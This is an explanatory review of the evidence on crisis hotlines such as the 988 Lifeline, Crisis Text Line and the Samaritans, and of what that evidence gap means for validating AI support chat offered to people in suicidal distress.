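# Validating AI support chat for people in distress: what the evidence gap in crisis hotlines does and does not predict

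## Crisis hotlines, AI support chat and what validation means

A crisis hotline is a phone, text or chat service in which trained volunteers or paid staff respond to people in acute distress. The national hotline in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independently run centers that has used the number 988 since July 2022. The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) oversees the network, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it. People contact the Lifeline about suicidal thoughts, drug use, other emotional distress, or worries about a relative.

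People in the same kind of distress now also write to chatbots. AI support chat is a service in which a language model (a program that composes text in reply to text) answers distressed users instead of a person.

Millions of people use crisis hotlines, but few studies show what happened to them afterwards. The effectiveness gap is the difference between how widely people use a service and how well anyone has shown its effect on their outcomes. AI support chat could end up with the same gap, or its developers could close some of it through validation before deployment. This validation is evidence, gathered before general release, that a service does what its maker claims at an acceptable rate of harm.

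### What happens in a hotline contact

A caller to 988 hears a short menu, then hold music, then a counselor. In *Suicide Prevention* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains how 988 routes calls, texts and chats. Calls generally go to a center near the caller's approximate location, while texts are routed by the phone's area code and chats by a zip code the user enters. If no local counselor answers in time, generally two minutes for a call or five for a text or chat, the contact goes to a national backup center.

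Counselors who answer the 988 Lifeline in the United States are usually paid. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) surveyed leaders at 159 of the 206 centers. Of these centers, 118 had only paid counselors, 40 had both paid staff and volunteers, and one had only volunteers. In Australia, by contrast, 59% of the 422 crisis supporters from 38 helplines who answered the survey in *Holding the Line* were volunteers.

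*Saving Lives in America* (2024), SAMHSA's quality plan for 988, sets the minimum training for new counselors: the core online courses, at least eight live role-plays with a trainer or supervisor, two simulated conversations, and 10 to 20 hours of watching an experienced colleague. Training seems to have been less consistent in practice. KFF Health News' *988-Hotline Counselors Air Concerns* describes a small survey in which most responding counselors had trained for four weeks or less and did not consider it adequate.

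988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, contains two required questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether the person has done anything to harm themselves today. Counselors may use their own words but should ask within roughly the first five minutes of a call or five to seven messages of a chat. If the person answers yes to the first question, the counselor more fully assesses their desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers" (whatever holds them back). If they answer yes to the second, the counselor must find out at once whether an attempt is in progress. The counselor then listens, fills in any missing information, and works out a safety plan with the person,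 covering warning signs, ways of coping, people and professionals to turn to, and how to make the surroundings safer.

The risk assessment ends in the counselor's judgment rather than a score. A person is at imminent risk if the counselor believes that, without action, they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) remind developers who hope to copy this judgment that no one can make that prediction with any certainty.

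Most contacts end with talk, a plan or a referral, in which the counselor points the person to a local service such as a clinic. In a "warm" transfer, the counselor connects the person to the service directly, and the center needs the person's consent before it shares identifying details. Active rescue means sending emergency services to a person at imminent risk of suicide without that person's consent. The Lifeline dropped the term from its policy in December 2022, though a former crisis line director told Mad in America that the new policy was functionally not that different. Under the current rules, a counselor may send help without consent only as a last resort, when the person cannot or will not act to keep themselves safe or an attempt has already begun. A supervisor reviews every emergency dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.

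Counselors also send emergency services to people who agree to it, and the overall dispatch rate depends on which calls are counted. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, compiled reports from centers that answered almost two million calls between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, and found that counselors sent emergency services on 2.0% of them. Among the calls that these centers classed as imminent risk, about 25% led to a dispatch with consent and another 25% to one without. In a further 8%, responders could not find the person. Rates also differ widely between centers. In 2007 records from four centers, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some of that spread may come from differences in callers or record-keeping, but it is a reason for caution about treating "the hotline" as a uniform standard for comparison with an AI system.

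Trans Lifeline, a rival hotline, argues in *The Problem With 988* (2024) for ending all interventions without consent. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults were concerned that using 988 would bring law enforcement. A caller with that worry has a reason to say less, which would affect the risk assessment and any research based on it.

Hotline callers are only partly anonymous. The Wyoming Department of Health tells residents that they do not have to give any personal data to get help, and the Lifeline treats conversations as confidential. But SAMHSA requires centers' phone systems to display the caller's number, so that a counselor can call back after a dropped line or follow up when someone is at imminent risk. In research data, callers are much closer to fully anonymous. The national data in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues,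 2025) contained no demographic details or information on repeat contacts, so the study could not distinguish one person calling ten times from ten people calling once.

### Kinds of AI support chat

Most AI support chat takes place on products not designed for it. Some users of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tell them about wanting to die. Saltz and Leibowicz call these products the default AI therapy for many people in crisis. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer company rather than treatment, raise much the same problem.

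Purpose-built systems, such as Wysa, are chatbots that a company designs and offers for mental health support. They have fewer users, but those users come for a known reason, and the maker says what the product is for.

A hotline could also run its own automated responder, to answer while people wait or in place of a counselor. The 988 network does not currently allow this. SAMHSA's plan requires "trained, live crisis counselors" to answer 988 contacts, and it forbids even an automated attendant that makes callers press a key to reach center staff. But these rules cover only 988 contacts. About 200 of the country's 573 hotline call centers belonged to the network in 2024, and most of the centers in the survey by Matthews and colleagues also answer other lines.

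The distinction matters because validation tests a claim, and each type of system involves a different claim. The maker of a purpose-built system might claim that users' symptoms improve. A hotline that installed an automated responder would have to claim that callers do at least as well with it as with the counselor or queue it replaces. The claim for a general-purpose chatbot is harder to identify. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had taught the model to recognize distress better, de-escalate conversations and guide people toward professional care. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company's plans that autumn included easier access to emergency services and a way for users to add trusted contacts. These are promises about how the system behaves and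 where it sends people, not about whether users will be better off, so they include no claim about outcomes for a validator to test.

### How many people use each

Purtle and colleagues counted 16.3 million contacts with 988 from July 2022 to December 2024, including 1.8 million routed to the separate Veterans Crisis Line. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports a total of 23.3 million contacts by March 2026, made up of 15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats. That total excludes about 3 million contacts with the veterans' line. Monthly volume has often approached or passed 700,000 since late 2025.

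Some people contact 988 more than once, so the number of contacts is higher than the number of people who have used it. To estimate the number of people, Purtle and colleagues used figures on repeat use from a different service, Crisis Text Line, and assumed that each person had contacted 988 twice on average. On that assumption, 2.4% of the population had ever used 988 by the end of 2024. With an average of four contacts each, the estimate would be 1.2%.

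OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that this share is about 1.2 million people a week. By comparison, 988 receives 700,000 contacts a month, or about 160,000 a week.

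The figures for ChatGPT and 988 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that seven times as many suicidal people turn to ChatGPT as to 988. ChatGPT has users all over the world, while 988 serves one country, and many people who contact 988 are not suicidal. OpenAI's number also comes from software that flags conversations, which is error-prone when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users truly express suicidal intent, and that the software flags 80 of them along with one in a thousand of everyone else. It will then flag about 180 people, about 100 of them wrongly. These error rates are invented for illustration, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says that its estimates may change materially. The order of magnitude holds despite these doubts. Even if more than half the flags were wrong, hundreds of thousands of people a week would be telling one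 chatbot about planning or intending suicide.

Young people are a particular concern. Saltz and Leibowicz cite data indicating that up to one in eight American adolescents have used general-purpose and companion chatbots for this sort of support.

### Process measures, proximal outcomes and distal outcomes

Usage counts measure a service's reach, not its benefit. According to GAO, SAMHSA mainly tracks the capacity of 988 by contact volume, the share of contacts answered and the average time to answer, none of which measures benefit either. Counselors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, but finding out whether those calls helped requires examining the conversations or what happened to the callers afterward.

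In a hypothetical case, a woman calls a crisis hotline late one evening and tells the counselor she has been thinking about suicide for a week.

A process measure is a rating of what the responder did. For example, a supervisor listens to a recording, notes that the counselor asked the caller about suicidal thoughts, explored her intent and made a safety plan with her, and scores the call at 85%. Centers in the 988 network must rate between 0.5% and 3% of their contacts each month in roughly this way, and 90% of counselors should score 70% or higher.

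A proximal outcome is a change in the caller, measured during the conversation or just after it. For example, a caller might rate her distress as nine out of ten at the start and five at the end.

A distal outcome is a result measured days to years after the conversation, such as whether the person went to the clinic the counselor suggested, whether they attempted suicide in the following year, or whether they are still alive.

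Following the protocol, making the caller feel better and keeping her alive may usually go together, but each can fail without the others. The counselor may do everything on the form and leave the caller feeling no better. The caller may hang up calmer and attempt suicide within the week. She may also end the call furious that the counselor sent the police, and be alive a year later because they came.

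Gould and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, interviewed suicidal callers after their calls. Nearly 98% thought the call had helped, and 88.1% thought it had stopped them from killing themselves. The second figure reflects callers' own beliefs about what would have happened without the call, rather than a distal outcome, and it comes only from people who lived and agreed to an interview. Callers who perceived more good practice in the counselor were also more likely to call the conversation effective. Since both ratings came from the same person, general gratitude could account for part of that link.

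SAMHSA does collect one kind of information about later outcomes. When a center learns that someone who contacted 988 has died by suicide or come to severe harm, it must report the event within 24 hours. These reports are useful for finding mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate how often such events occur, because centers never learn most of what happens to callers who gave no name.

If the same woman types her message to a chatbot, the process measure becomes a check of the replies against written criteria. OpenAI used automated grading to check replies in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. It reported that the October 2025 version of its GPT-5 model complied with the company's desired behavior 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated responses in mental health conversations agreed with each other between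 71% and 77% of the time, so the criteria leave room for dispute. As with the counselor, a high score means only that the reply was of the approved kind. Someone would have to ask the woman to find out whether she slept that night or saw a doctor that month.

### When one gap predicts another

A lack of outcome data for crisis hotlines predicts a similar lack for AI support chat only if the two share its causes. If hotlines lacked the data purely because callers give no names, a company whose users log in would not face that obstacle, and the hotline record would be no guide to what the company could find out. If the data were missing because suicide is rare even among people who call, so that only an enormous study could detect a change, AI support chat would face the same problem. The prediction therefore depends on which causes of the hotline gap also hold for AI support chat, and whether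 AI support chat adds causes of its own. Frequent model updates are an obvious candidate for an added cause, since a study of one version may not describe the next.

It also matters what kind of gap one has in mind, because people use the same words for three quite different situations.

Sometimes nobody has measured the effect because of a lack of money, effort or priority, and a study can fill that gap. SAMHSA, for example, has planned an evaluation of 988 and related crisis services that is meant to cover both the outcomes of interventions and how the system responds.

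The claim that nobody *can* measure the effect is much stronger, and anyone making it needs to specify the outcome and method they mean. For example, researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal callers at random to a phone that no one answers, but they can assign counselors to different kinds of training and compare what happens to the callers.

Showing that a hotline or chatbot does not work requires a study large and careful enough to have detected a worthwhile benefit if there were one. A shortage of studies is not evidence of success or failure.

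Someone who has to approve an AI service would act differently in each case. If no one has measured the effect, it is sensible to ask for a study before general release. If a particular outcome, such as deaths over the following year, cannot feasibly be measured, the developer has to measure the closest feasible outcome and narrow the claim to match. If a good study has found no benefit, the developer no longer has a claim of benefit to validate.

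## What studies of hotline conversations measured and found

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) is the broadest review of research on crisis hotlines and covers work published between January 1990 and May 2018. It screened 757 studies and kept the 33 that reported an outcome of the contact, such as a caller's mood at the end, a referral, a later visit to a clinic or a death. Only two were randomized trials. About 80% had a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how the researchers chose callers, measured them or followed them up could account for much of the result.

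Two reviewers independently rated each study's risk of bias. In the final ratings, only one study was at low risk and five were at moderate risk. Many researchers left out the callers at highest risk of suicide or approached only some callers. Most did not account for anything besides the call that might have changed how a caller felt. Some used unvalidated questionnaires, and those who followed up weeks later often lost a large share of callers.

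Most of the studies were either cross-sectional, measuring callers or calls at a single point in time, or before-after studies, which compare the same users at the start and end of contact and have no comparison group. Sixteen of the 33 studies collected no data after the conversation ended, so they could capture only immediate outcomes. The other 17 measured outcomes between one week and four years later. Hoffberg and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low but concluded that it supports continuing and expanding hotlines. These judgments are compatible because a health agency can reasonably keep a service running on weak evidence if the alternative is that nobody answers the phone. That argument is harder to make for a new service that nobody depends on yet.

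Of 53 peer-reviewed studies of hotlines in the United States from 2012 to 2021, only six treated the hotline itself as the intervention, and none of those six had a control group. Another 25 mainly described the callers and responders, and 14 dealt with other interventions such as staff training or publicity campaigns. An older review by Hvidt and colleagues, which *Intervention among Suicidal Men* summarizes, found 18 studies from 45 years. It concluded that hotlines can reduce imminent risk at the time of the call, but that the research designs are weak.

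### Why a 2026 review calls the evidence robust

Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, are more confident, describing the evidence for crisis services by voice or text as "robust". To gather evidence for Germany's national suicide prevention strategy, they searched for studies, published between 2005 and September 2025, of services that adults with suicidal thoughts can reach without a referral, a long wait or a high cost. They found 24 studies, 16 of which concerned crisis services by voice (nine) or text (seven).

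They do not define the word, but they support it by citing agreement between studies. Callers and texters in North America, Europe, Taiwan and Lebanon reported less distress or fewer suicidal thoughts after the contact, or raters judged that they had less. The one exception among the 16 studies was of a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to each other. Of those surveyed, 35% felt better afterward, 12% felt worse and 53% noticed no change.

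Spahn and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies. The usual guidance does not require grading for a scoping review like theirs, which maps the existing research on a topic. They acknowledge that most of the studies were observational, followed people only briefly and cannot establish cause. So "robust" here means that many studies point the same way, which does not contradict the low rating that Hoffberg and colleagues gave. At least five of the 16 crisis-service studies were also among the 33 in the earlier review.

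Researchers in different countries have found a drop in callers' distress using trained listeners, keypad ratings before and after the call, and online surveys. Each method has its own weaknesses, so the drop is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. But agreement between studies can't correct a flaw they share. For example, if the surveys all miss callers who hang up angry, they will all overstate how pleased callers were.

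The nine voice studies varied in what they measured, though Spahn and colleagues report that all of them showed a reduction in suicidal distress. One measured whether callers took up a referral, and another asked about follow-up calls rather than the original one. A third covered 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centers in Quebec. Hoffberg and colleagues report from the same research that suicidal urgency, on a seven-point scale, fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and stayed the same in 76%. Average urgency did fall by a statistically significant amount, but most calls showed no change. The scale may partly explain this, because its lowest point is thinking about suicide without a plan, and a caller who starts there cannot score any lower.

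### Listening in on calls

In silent monitoring, trained raters listen to live calls unnoticed and score both the caller and the responder. A rater might score how distressed, hopeless or confused the caller sounds in the opening minutes, record what the responder does during the call, and score the caller again at the end. Two raters can score the same calls and compare their scores to check that the results do not depend on who is listening.

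Studying the conversations themselves has a large advantage over surveys because callers don't have to agree to take part or answer any questions, so the data can include people who would never fill in a form. The same conversation also provides both a process measure and a proximal outcome, so researchers can examine which kinds of response are associated with improvement.

Raters who listen to calls can only infer what the caller feels. Two raters may agree that a caller sounds calmer when she has only gone quiet. Hoffberg and colleagues likewise note that several teams have shown that their raters agree with each other, but that further work is needed to show that the ratings measure what they are supposed to. Raters also hear the counselor, and after twenty minutes of skilled, warm conversation they may expect the caller to feel better and score accordingly. The ratings also cover only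 the call itself, so they don't measure how the caller feels afterward.

As Hoffberg and colleagues describe, Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 1,431 calls to the Hopeline Network, a forerunner of today's 988 Lifeline, between August 2003 and May 2004. Callers improved on average, but many individual measures did not change significantly. Callers improved more when the responder was supportive and made good contact. Calls were less likely to end in a hang-up when the responder was empathetic, respectful and collaborative. Results differed significantly between centers.

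The raters often heard poor responses. Responders did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6% of calls, or about 220, the responder fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls the responder told the caller to go ahead and die by suicide. In two cases the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the responder had not, so silent monitors need a plan for intervening.

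These figures are useful to anyone comparing AI support chat with human counselors, because such comparisons often assume an ideal counselor who does everything in the manual. But they are more than 20 years old. Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten California hotlines in 2014. Responders asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centers belonging to the national Lifeline and 52% at other centers. Distress fell during 43% of calls on average, ranging from 28% to 64% across centers. Callers to Lifeline centers were more likely to end the call less distressed, but these centers may differ from the others in funding, staff or clientele, so membership may not be the reason.

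Recordings allow much the same analysis without a live listener. King and colleagues had two independent raters score 100 taped calls made to an Australian children's helpline in 1998 and 1999. By the end of the calls, suicidal thoughts had decreased, mental state had improved and far fewer callers were at imminent risk, though 14% were still suicidal. In a more recent study that Spahn and colleagues include, coders compared the first and last segments of 647 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line and found less distress, fewer suicidal thoughts and less urgency in the last segment.

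Responders' own records are the weakest source of this kind. An earlier analysis of 646 calls to the veterans' line classed 84% as ending favorably, which meant that the responder had resolved the matter or made a referral. A call would therefore count as a success even if the caller accepted a phone number only to end an unhelpful conversation.

### A trial of training, not of hotlines

The strongest study of what happens during a call is an experiment in which some counselors received extra training. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) examines this training, known as ASIST, as the national Lifeline introduced it. Centers received the training at different times, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Silent monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centers in 2008 and 2009.

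Callers who reached an ASIST-trained counselor were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end of the call (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). The odds are the number of callers who seemed less suicidal divided by the number who did not, and they were 74% higher with trained counselors. The number of extra callers this represents depends on the starting rate. If 40 in 100 callers seemed less suicidal after talking to an untrained counselor, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 54. If only 10 in 100 did, it would rise to about 16. Callers who reached trained counselors were also more likely to seem less depressed (odds ratio 1.31), less overwhelmed (1.46) and more hopeful (1.35).

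Because the training was randomly timed, this result is much more persuasive than the correlations from ordinary monitoring. When a counselor is warm and a caller is calmer in the same call, the warmth may have calmed the caller, or the caller may have been easy to talk to and brought out the warmth. But a caller in 2008 could not influence whether the center had already received its training.

The trained counselors were more likely than the untrained ones to explore callers' reasons for living (odds ratio 1.46) and their ambivalence about dying (1.65), but no more likely to ask about suicide plans, preparations, intent or earlier attempts. A checklist made up only of risk questions would have given the two groups about the same score, even though their callers ended the calls in different states. The trial did not assign these behaviors one by one, so it cannot show which of them made the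 difference. Still, its results are a reason not to treat a high score for risk assessment, by a person or a chatbot, as a measure of benefit.

In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) found no difference in users' outcomes after a Dutch chat service trained some of its counselors in motivational interviewing, a technique for drawing out a person's own reasons to change.

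The ASIST trial compared two ways of answering calls. Every caller reached a counselor, so the trial could not measure the effect of having a hotline versus not having one. It also did not measure anything after the call ended.

The other randomized trial in the 2020 review resembles an ordinary hotline conversation even less. Mishara and colleagues assigned relatives and friends who had called about a suicidal man to one of four programs, including an information session and a course of telephone support. Over the next six months, the callers reported fewer suicide attempts and less serious suicidal thinking among the men, who did not report on their own state. No program did better than another, and the trial had no group without a program. The researchers dropped one planned arm, a family session, because too few people took part. Hoffberg and colleagues found errors in the reported numbers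 and rated the trial at high risk of bias, while Spahn and colleagues do not class it as randomized.

### Calling people back

Researchers have to reach callers again to find out whether a better mood lasts. Kalafat and colleagues studied 1,617 people who were in crisis but not suicidal when they called American hotlines between March 2003 and July 2004. The researchers interviewed 49.5% of them again, on average 13 days later. Distress, confusion, depression, anger, anxiety, helplessness and hopelessness had all fallen during the call and had fallen further by the interview.

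The fall could have continued because the call set people on a better course, or because most crises ease within two weeks. Of those interviewed, 11.7% had had suicidal thoughts since the call, so some callers who do not present as suicidal will soon be at risk. Including the missing half could change any of these figures, because the people who took part had been more overwhelmed and had received more referrals than those who did not.

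About 58% of the callers interviewed had made a plan with the counselor, and only 35 of them had not carried out any of it. Callers followed through less often on referrals. Of 392 people whom counselors referred to a mental health service, a third had made or kept an appointment.

*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* summarizes a 2007 companion study of callers who were already suicidal. Their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Over the following weeks hopelessness and pain continued to fall, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again. In the newer interviews, from 2020 and 2021, 97.7% described the call as helpful, but a similar share, 40.8%, had thought about killing themselves in the roughly two weeks since.

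Both answers can be true, since a call can help someone through one night without resolving what led them to call. But a service that relied on helpfulness ratings could not have identified who was still in danger. Among callers who had been extremely likely to act on their suicidal thoughts at the time of the call, 51.6% had suicidal thoughts afterward, compared with 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the call. Callers who had made a plan for a future crisis were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot, but they were not significantly less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since.

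A proximal outcome may be more informative if it measures the danger directly. In the 2007 study, intent to die at the end of the call was the best independent predictor of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the next few weeks, so changes in intent during a conversation are worth measuring. But this finding does not show that lowering intent reduces later risk to the same degree, because callers who end a call with less intent may have been at lower risk from the start.

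The same interviews illustrate that problem. Half of the callers who were in mental health treatment had suicidal thoughts after the call, compared with a third of those who were not in treatment. This is probably because people with more severe problems are more likely to be in treatment, not because treatment causes suicidal thoughts. A similar difference between groups could make a good hotline look harmful or a useless one look good.

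Follow-up studies also lose people at each step. Counselors asked 1,169 suicidal callers whether researchers might contact them, and 900 agreed. The researchers picked 642 of these at random, 22 of whom were ineligible, and completed 437 interviews. Counselors never asked callers who needed emergency services, so the callers in most urgent need are missing. The study of callers at imminent risk, which covered 491 calls in 2012, avoided this problem by questioning the counselors instead. They reported that about three quarters of the callers cooperated in keeping themselves safe, but they were assessing their own calls.

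Official records can show whether callers got care even if they would not answer a follow-up call. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs both the veterans' crisis line and a health system, so Britton and colleagues could link call records from 2010 to medical files for 13,444 callers with a referral. Within seven days, 91% of those who had used the health system before had received in-person care, as had 71% of those who had not. By comparison, of 654 callers to the general Lifeline whom counselors had referred to care, 41.9% told interviewers about two weeks later that they had followed through. Among people with health insurance, 59.6% had used a mental health referral, compared with 35.6% of people without it, so whether a referral leads to care depends partly on whether the caller can pay for it.

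The veterans' figures are impressive, but most of these callers were already patients, and some would have come in that week without calling. Studies of deaths also rely on official records, and in those studies it is even harder to tell what would have happened without the hotline.

### Surveys of chat and text users

AI support chat most resembles the hotline services that work in writing, and research on those is more recent. Hoffberg and colleagues found three studies of crisis chat and none of texting. Two very large surveys have appeared since then, one covering Lifeline Crisis Chat, the online chat service of what is now 988, and the other covering Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022) designed the text survey to match the chat survey and analyzed it in *Crisis text-line interventions*, so the two are easier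 to compare than most. The table also includes two sets of interviews about phone services, the second with veterans whom a crisis line had referred to a suicide prevention team.

| Service | Method | People who answered | Found the contact helpful | Suicidal users who felt less suicidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeline, by phone | Interview about 13 days later | 437 | 97.7% | – |
| Veterans Crisis Line | Interview | 155 | almost 82% | – |
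| Crisis Text Line | Automated survey afterward | 85,877 | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| Lifeline Crisis Chat | Automated surveys before and after | 13,130 | 66.8% | 45% |

The helpfulness column can't be read as a ranking of phone, text and chat, because the studies surveyed different groups of people and collected their answers differently. About 84% of the people in the chat survey had current or recent suicidal thoughts, compared with 23% in the text survey, and suicidal texters were somewhat less likely than other texters to report good results. The phone figures come from people who agreed to talk to an interviewer. In the Lifeline study, the interviewers had crisis counseling experience and paid participants $50. It is easier to tell an automated form than an interviewer that a conversation didn't help.

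Users of Lifeline Crisis Chat also rated how upset they were before and after the chat, and were significantly less upset at the end. The figures for feeling less suicidal come only from the end of the chat, when users said whether they now felt less suicidal, about the same or more suicidal. Their answers reflect an impression of change, which may not match the difference between ratings made before and after.

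The low response rate is a serious problem for the text survey. Of the 380,850 people who texted Crisis Text Line for themselves during the year of the study, only 22.5% answered even the first question. The true share who found the conversation helpful would be about 20% if all the others had found it unhelpful, and about 97% if they had all found it helpful. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't show where between them the true share lies. Gould and colleagues tried to correct for the missing answers using 237 pieces of information about each conversation, and found that the adjustment made little difference to the profile of the people in the survey. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out that people who disliked the conversation were less inclined to rate it, since nobody knows what the nonrespondents thought.

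The survey data also leave out two groups. Crisis Text Line sends no survey after an active rescue, and it did not give the researchers surveys from conversations of fewer than ten messages, on the grounds that those texters had not really engaged. Some of those texters may have left because the first replies put them off. An AI service that evaluated itself only on conversations above a certain length would overestimate its performance in the same way.

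The base for the headline figure of 46.1% includes suicidal texters who skipped that question. Among those who answered it, about 60% felt less suicidal, 33% felt the same and 7% felt more suicidal. An average over all users would hide two groups that were more likely to feel worse. The first is frequent texters. Of suicidal texters who had contacted the service once during the year, 3.9% felt more suicidal at the end, compared with 10.3% of those who had done so more than ten times (on the base that includes skipped answers). The second is suicidal children under 14. Children under 14 were more likely than older teenagers and young adults to find the conversation helpful, but those who were suicidal were also more likely to end it feeling worse.

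Texters' belief that the counselor was genuinely concerned about them was by far the strongest predictor of a good rating. Among those who strongly agreed that the counselor was concerned, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. As in the Lifeline phone interviews, the same person gave both ratings, so gratitude may explain part of the link.

Smaller studies show how much the results depend on who is asked. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* (Côté and Lane, 2024) reports assessments from both counselors and users. Counselors thought the user felt better after 56.1% of 4,573 conversations and were unsure about another 34.1%, while 82.6% of the 259 suicidal users who completed a survey said they felt better. Counselors may be too cautious, satisfied users may be more willing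 to fill in surveys, or both may be true. According to *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, suicidal users of the German youth service krisenchat are also very satisfied, but the study used no standardized measures and did not follow anyone up.

Every written service produces transcripts automatically, but these often do not show whether a person's state changed. In 64% of 526 chats with the Dutch service 113 Online, raters could not judge whether suicidal ambivalence had changed, because people often do not write how they feel at the end. Transcripts do preserve everything the responder wrote, so they are much better for measuring process than outcomes.

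### The missing comparison with no contact

On average, people feel less distressed at the end of a hotline contact than at the beginning, and what the responder does affects the size of the drop. The studies don't show how much of the improvement the hotline caused, because none of them measured how distress changes over the same period in similar people who don't contact a hotline.

People tend to call when they feel their worst, so some would feel better an hour later even if they hadn't called (regression to the mean). Suppose that 43 of 100 callers are less distressed by the end of the call. If 30 would have calmed down anyway, 13 more people improved than would have without the calls, but if all 43 would have, the calls added nothing. The benefit could also be larger than the before-after figures suggest, because some callers whose distress stayed level might otherwise have become worse.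 Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by observing only people who got through, even if they study 80,000 callers instead of 400.

In the ASIST trial, trained and untrained counselors had different effects on their callers, so at least one group must have affected callers differently than no call would have. Probably all the counselors helped and the trained ones helped more, but the trial would have produced the same odds ratio if the trained counselors had made no difference and the untrained ones had made callers worse.

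A developer could give the Lifeline Crisis Chat survey to users of its own AI system and find that 45% of suicidal users felt less suicidal afterward, which would match the published result for the human service. Neither result would show that users improved more than they would have in the same hour without a chat.

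## Whether hotlines change suicide rates

Death records allow a comparison that studies of conversations do not. Officials register almost every death, so researchers can count the suicides in a town or an age group without knowing who called a hotline.

Comparing hotline users' suicide rate with everyone else's is a misleading way to judge whether a hotline works. Chan, Wong and Yip (2018), in *Exploring the use of telephone helpline pertaining to older adult suicide prevention*, studied the 106,583 people who used a Hong Kong helpline for older adults between 2012 and 2015. Both men and women among them had a suicide rate more than twice that of the city's older population. As with the Lifeline callers who were in treatment, the most likely reason is that users were at higher risk to begin with. Their rate would be double the ordinary one if they began at four times the ordinary risk and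 the helpline halved it, but also if they began at one and a half times the ordinary risk and the helpline raised it by a third.

Adjusting for known risk factors would not solve the problem. Chan and colleagues found a higher suicide risk among users who were male, lived alone, had a history of mental illness or had only recently started using the service. Their risk score, built from such factors, flagged 73% of the users who died by suicide but also 46% of those who did not. Factors that distinguish so poorly among users are unlikely to account for the differences between users and non-users.

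Studies of whole populations avoid this problem because they count users and non-users together. The usual design, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that gained a service with the change elsewhere over the same years. For example, if the suicide rate falls from 12 to 11 per 100,000 in towns that open a hotline and rises from 10 to 10.5 in towns that do not, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5 per 100,000. This assumes that without the hotline the rate in the first group would have risen as much as in the second, which nobody can check directly.

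The method also works only if the service reaches enough of the people who would otherwise die. If a hotline's callers account for 5% of a town's expected suicides and the hotline prevents one in ten of those deaths, the town's total falls by only 0.5%.

### British towns and American cities

The Samaritans, a British charity founded in 1953, was the first hotline to be tested for an effect on suicide rates. By 1969 it had more than 120 branches and over 50,000 clients a year. *A Comparison Between 'Samaritan Suicides' and Living Samaritan Clients* argues that the charity should be judged by whether it attracts suicidal people and prevents their deaths, because its most important aim was to prevent suicide.

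Britain's suicide rate fell during the 1960s as the Samaritans opened branches, and the charity saw a connection. Skeptics pointed out that medical care had also become easier to get and that one common means of suicide had become less dangerous. Comparing towns with and without a branch can help, because such changes reach both. Bagley found in 1968 that suicide rates had fallen in 15 towns with a branch and risen in matched towns without one.

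Jennings, Barraclough and Moss (1978) did not reproduce Bagley's result when they used other comparison towns. In *Have the Samaritans lowered the suicide rate?*, they matched the Samaritans towns with controls in four ways, each of which they considered better than Bagley's, and found no statistically significant difference with any of them. They concluded that this seriously weakened the scientific case for the Samaritans' effect on suicide, which is a narrower claim than that the Samaritans had no effect.

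The evidence from American cities is no clearer. Lester (1974), in *Effect of Suicide Prevention Centers on Suicide Rates in the United States*, compared rates in 1960 and 1968. The average rate fell from 12.5 to 12.1 per 100,000 in 17 cities with a suicide prevention center and rose from 9.2 to 9.5 in 25 cities without one, but neither change was statistically significant. When Lester used 1969 as the end year and a slightly different set of cities, the average rate rose in both groups, from 12.1 to 13.0 in cities with an established center and from 9.4 to 10.5 in cities without one. When Lester compared cities of similar size, the centers again had no significant effect.

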